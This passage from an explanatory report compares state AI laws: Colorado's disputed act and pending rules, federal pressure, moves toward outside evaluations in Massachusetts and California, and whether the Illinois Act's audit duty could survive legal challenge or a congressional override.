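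Accounts of the new law's other duties differ. Mills (2026) reported in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* that companies must also run risk management programs and assess the impact of their systems, but Addicting Info's summary lists neither duty. Neither account mentions an independent audit. The lawsuit over what remains was still under way in late October 2026, when Colorado was due to hold a hearing on detailed rules. Federal pressure also continued. Sequeira (2026) reported in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* that in July the administration published a proposal that specifically mentioned the Colorado act, although the state had already repealed it.

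Other states are moving towards outside checks. Massachusetts legislators are negotiating a bill that could require independent evaluations of AI models. In September 2026 California's governor ordered state agencies to recommend new safety measures, and Mills expects their recommendations to include outside evaluators.

The Illinois Act is harder to challenge on equal-protection grounds than Colorado's old law because it concerns catastrophic risk and sets no limits on unequal results between groups. Its supporters include Anthropic and OpenAI, two of the companies most likely to have to obey it, so the industry has less reason to sue. Congress could still override the Act even if it is constitutional, and would not have to replace the audit duty. If Congress overrode it before January 2028, the duty could end before anyone had carried out an audit.
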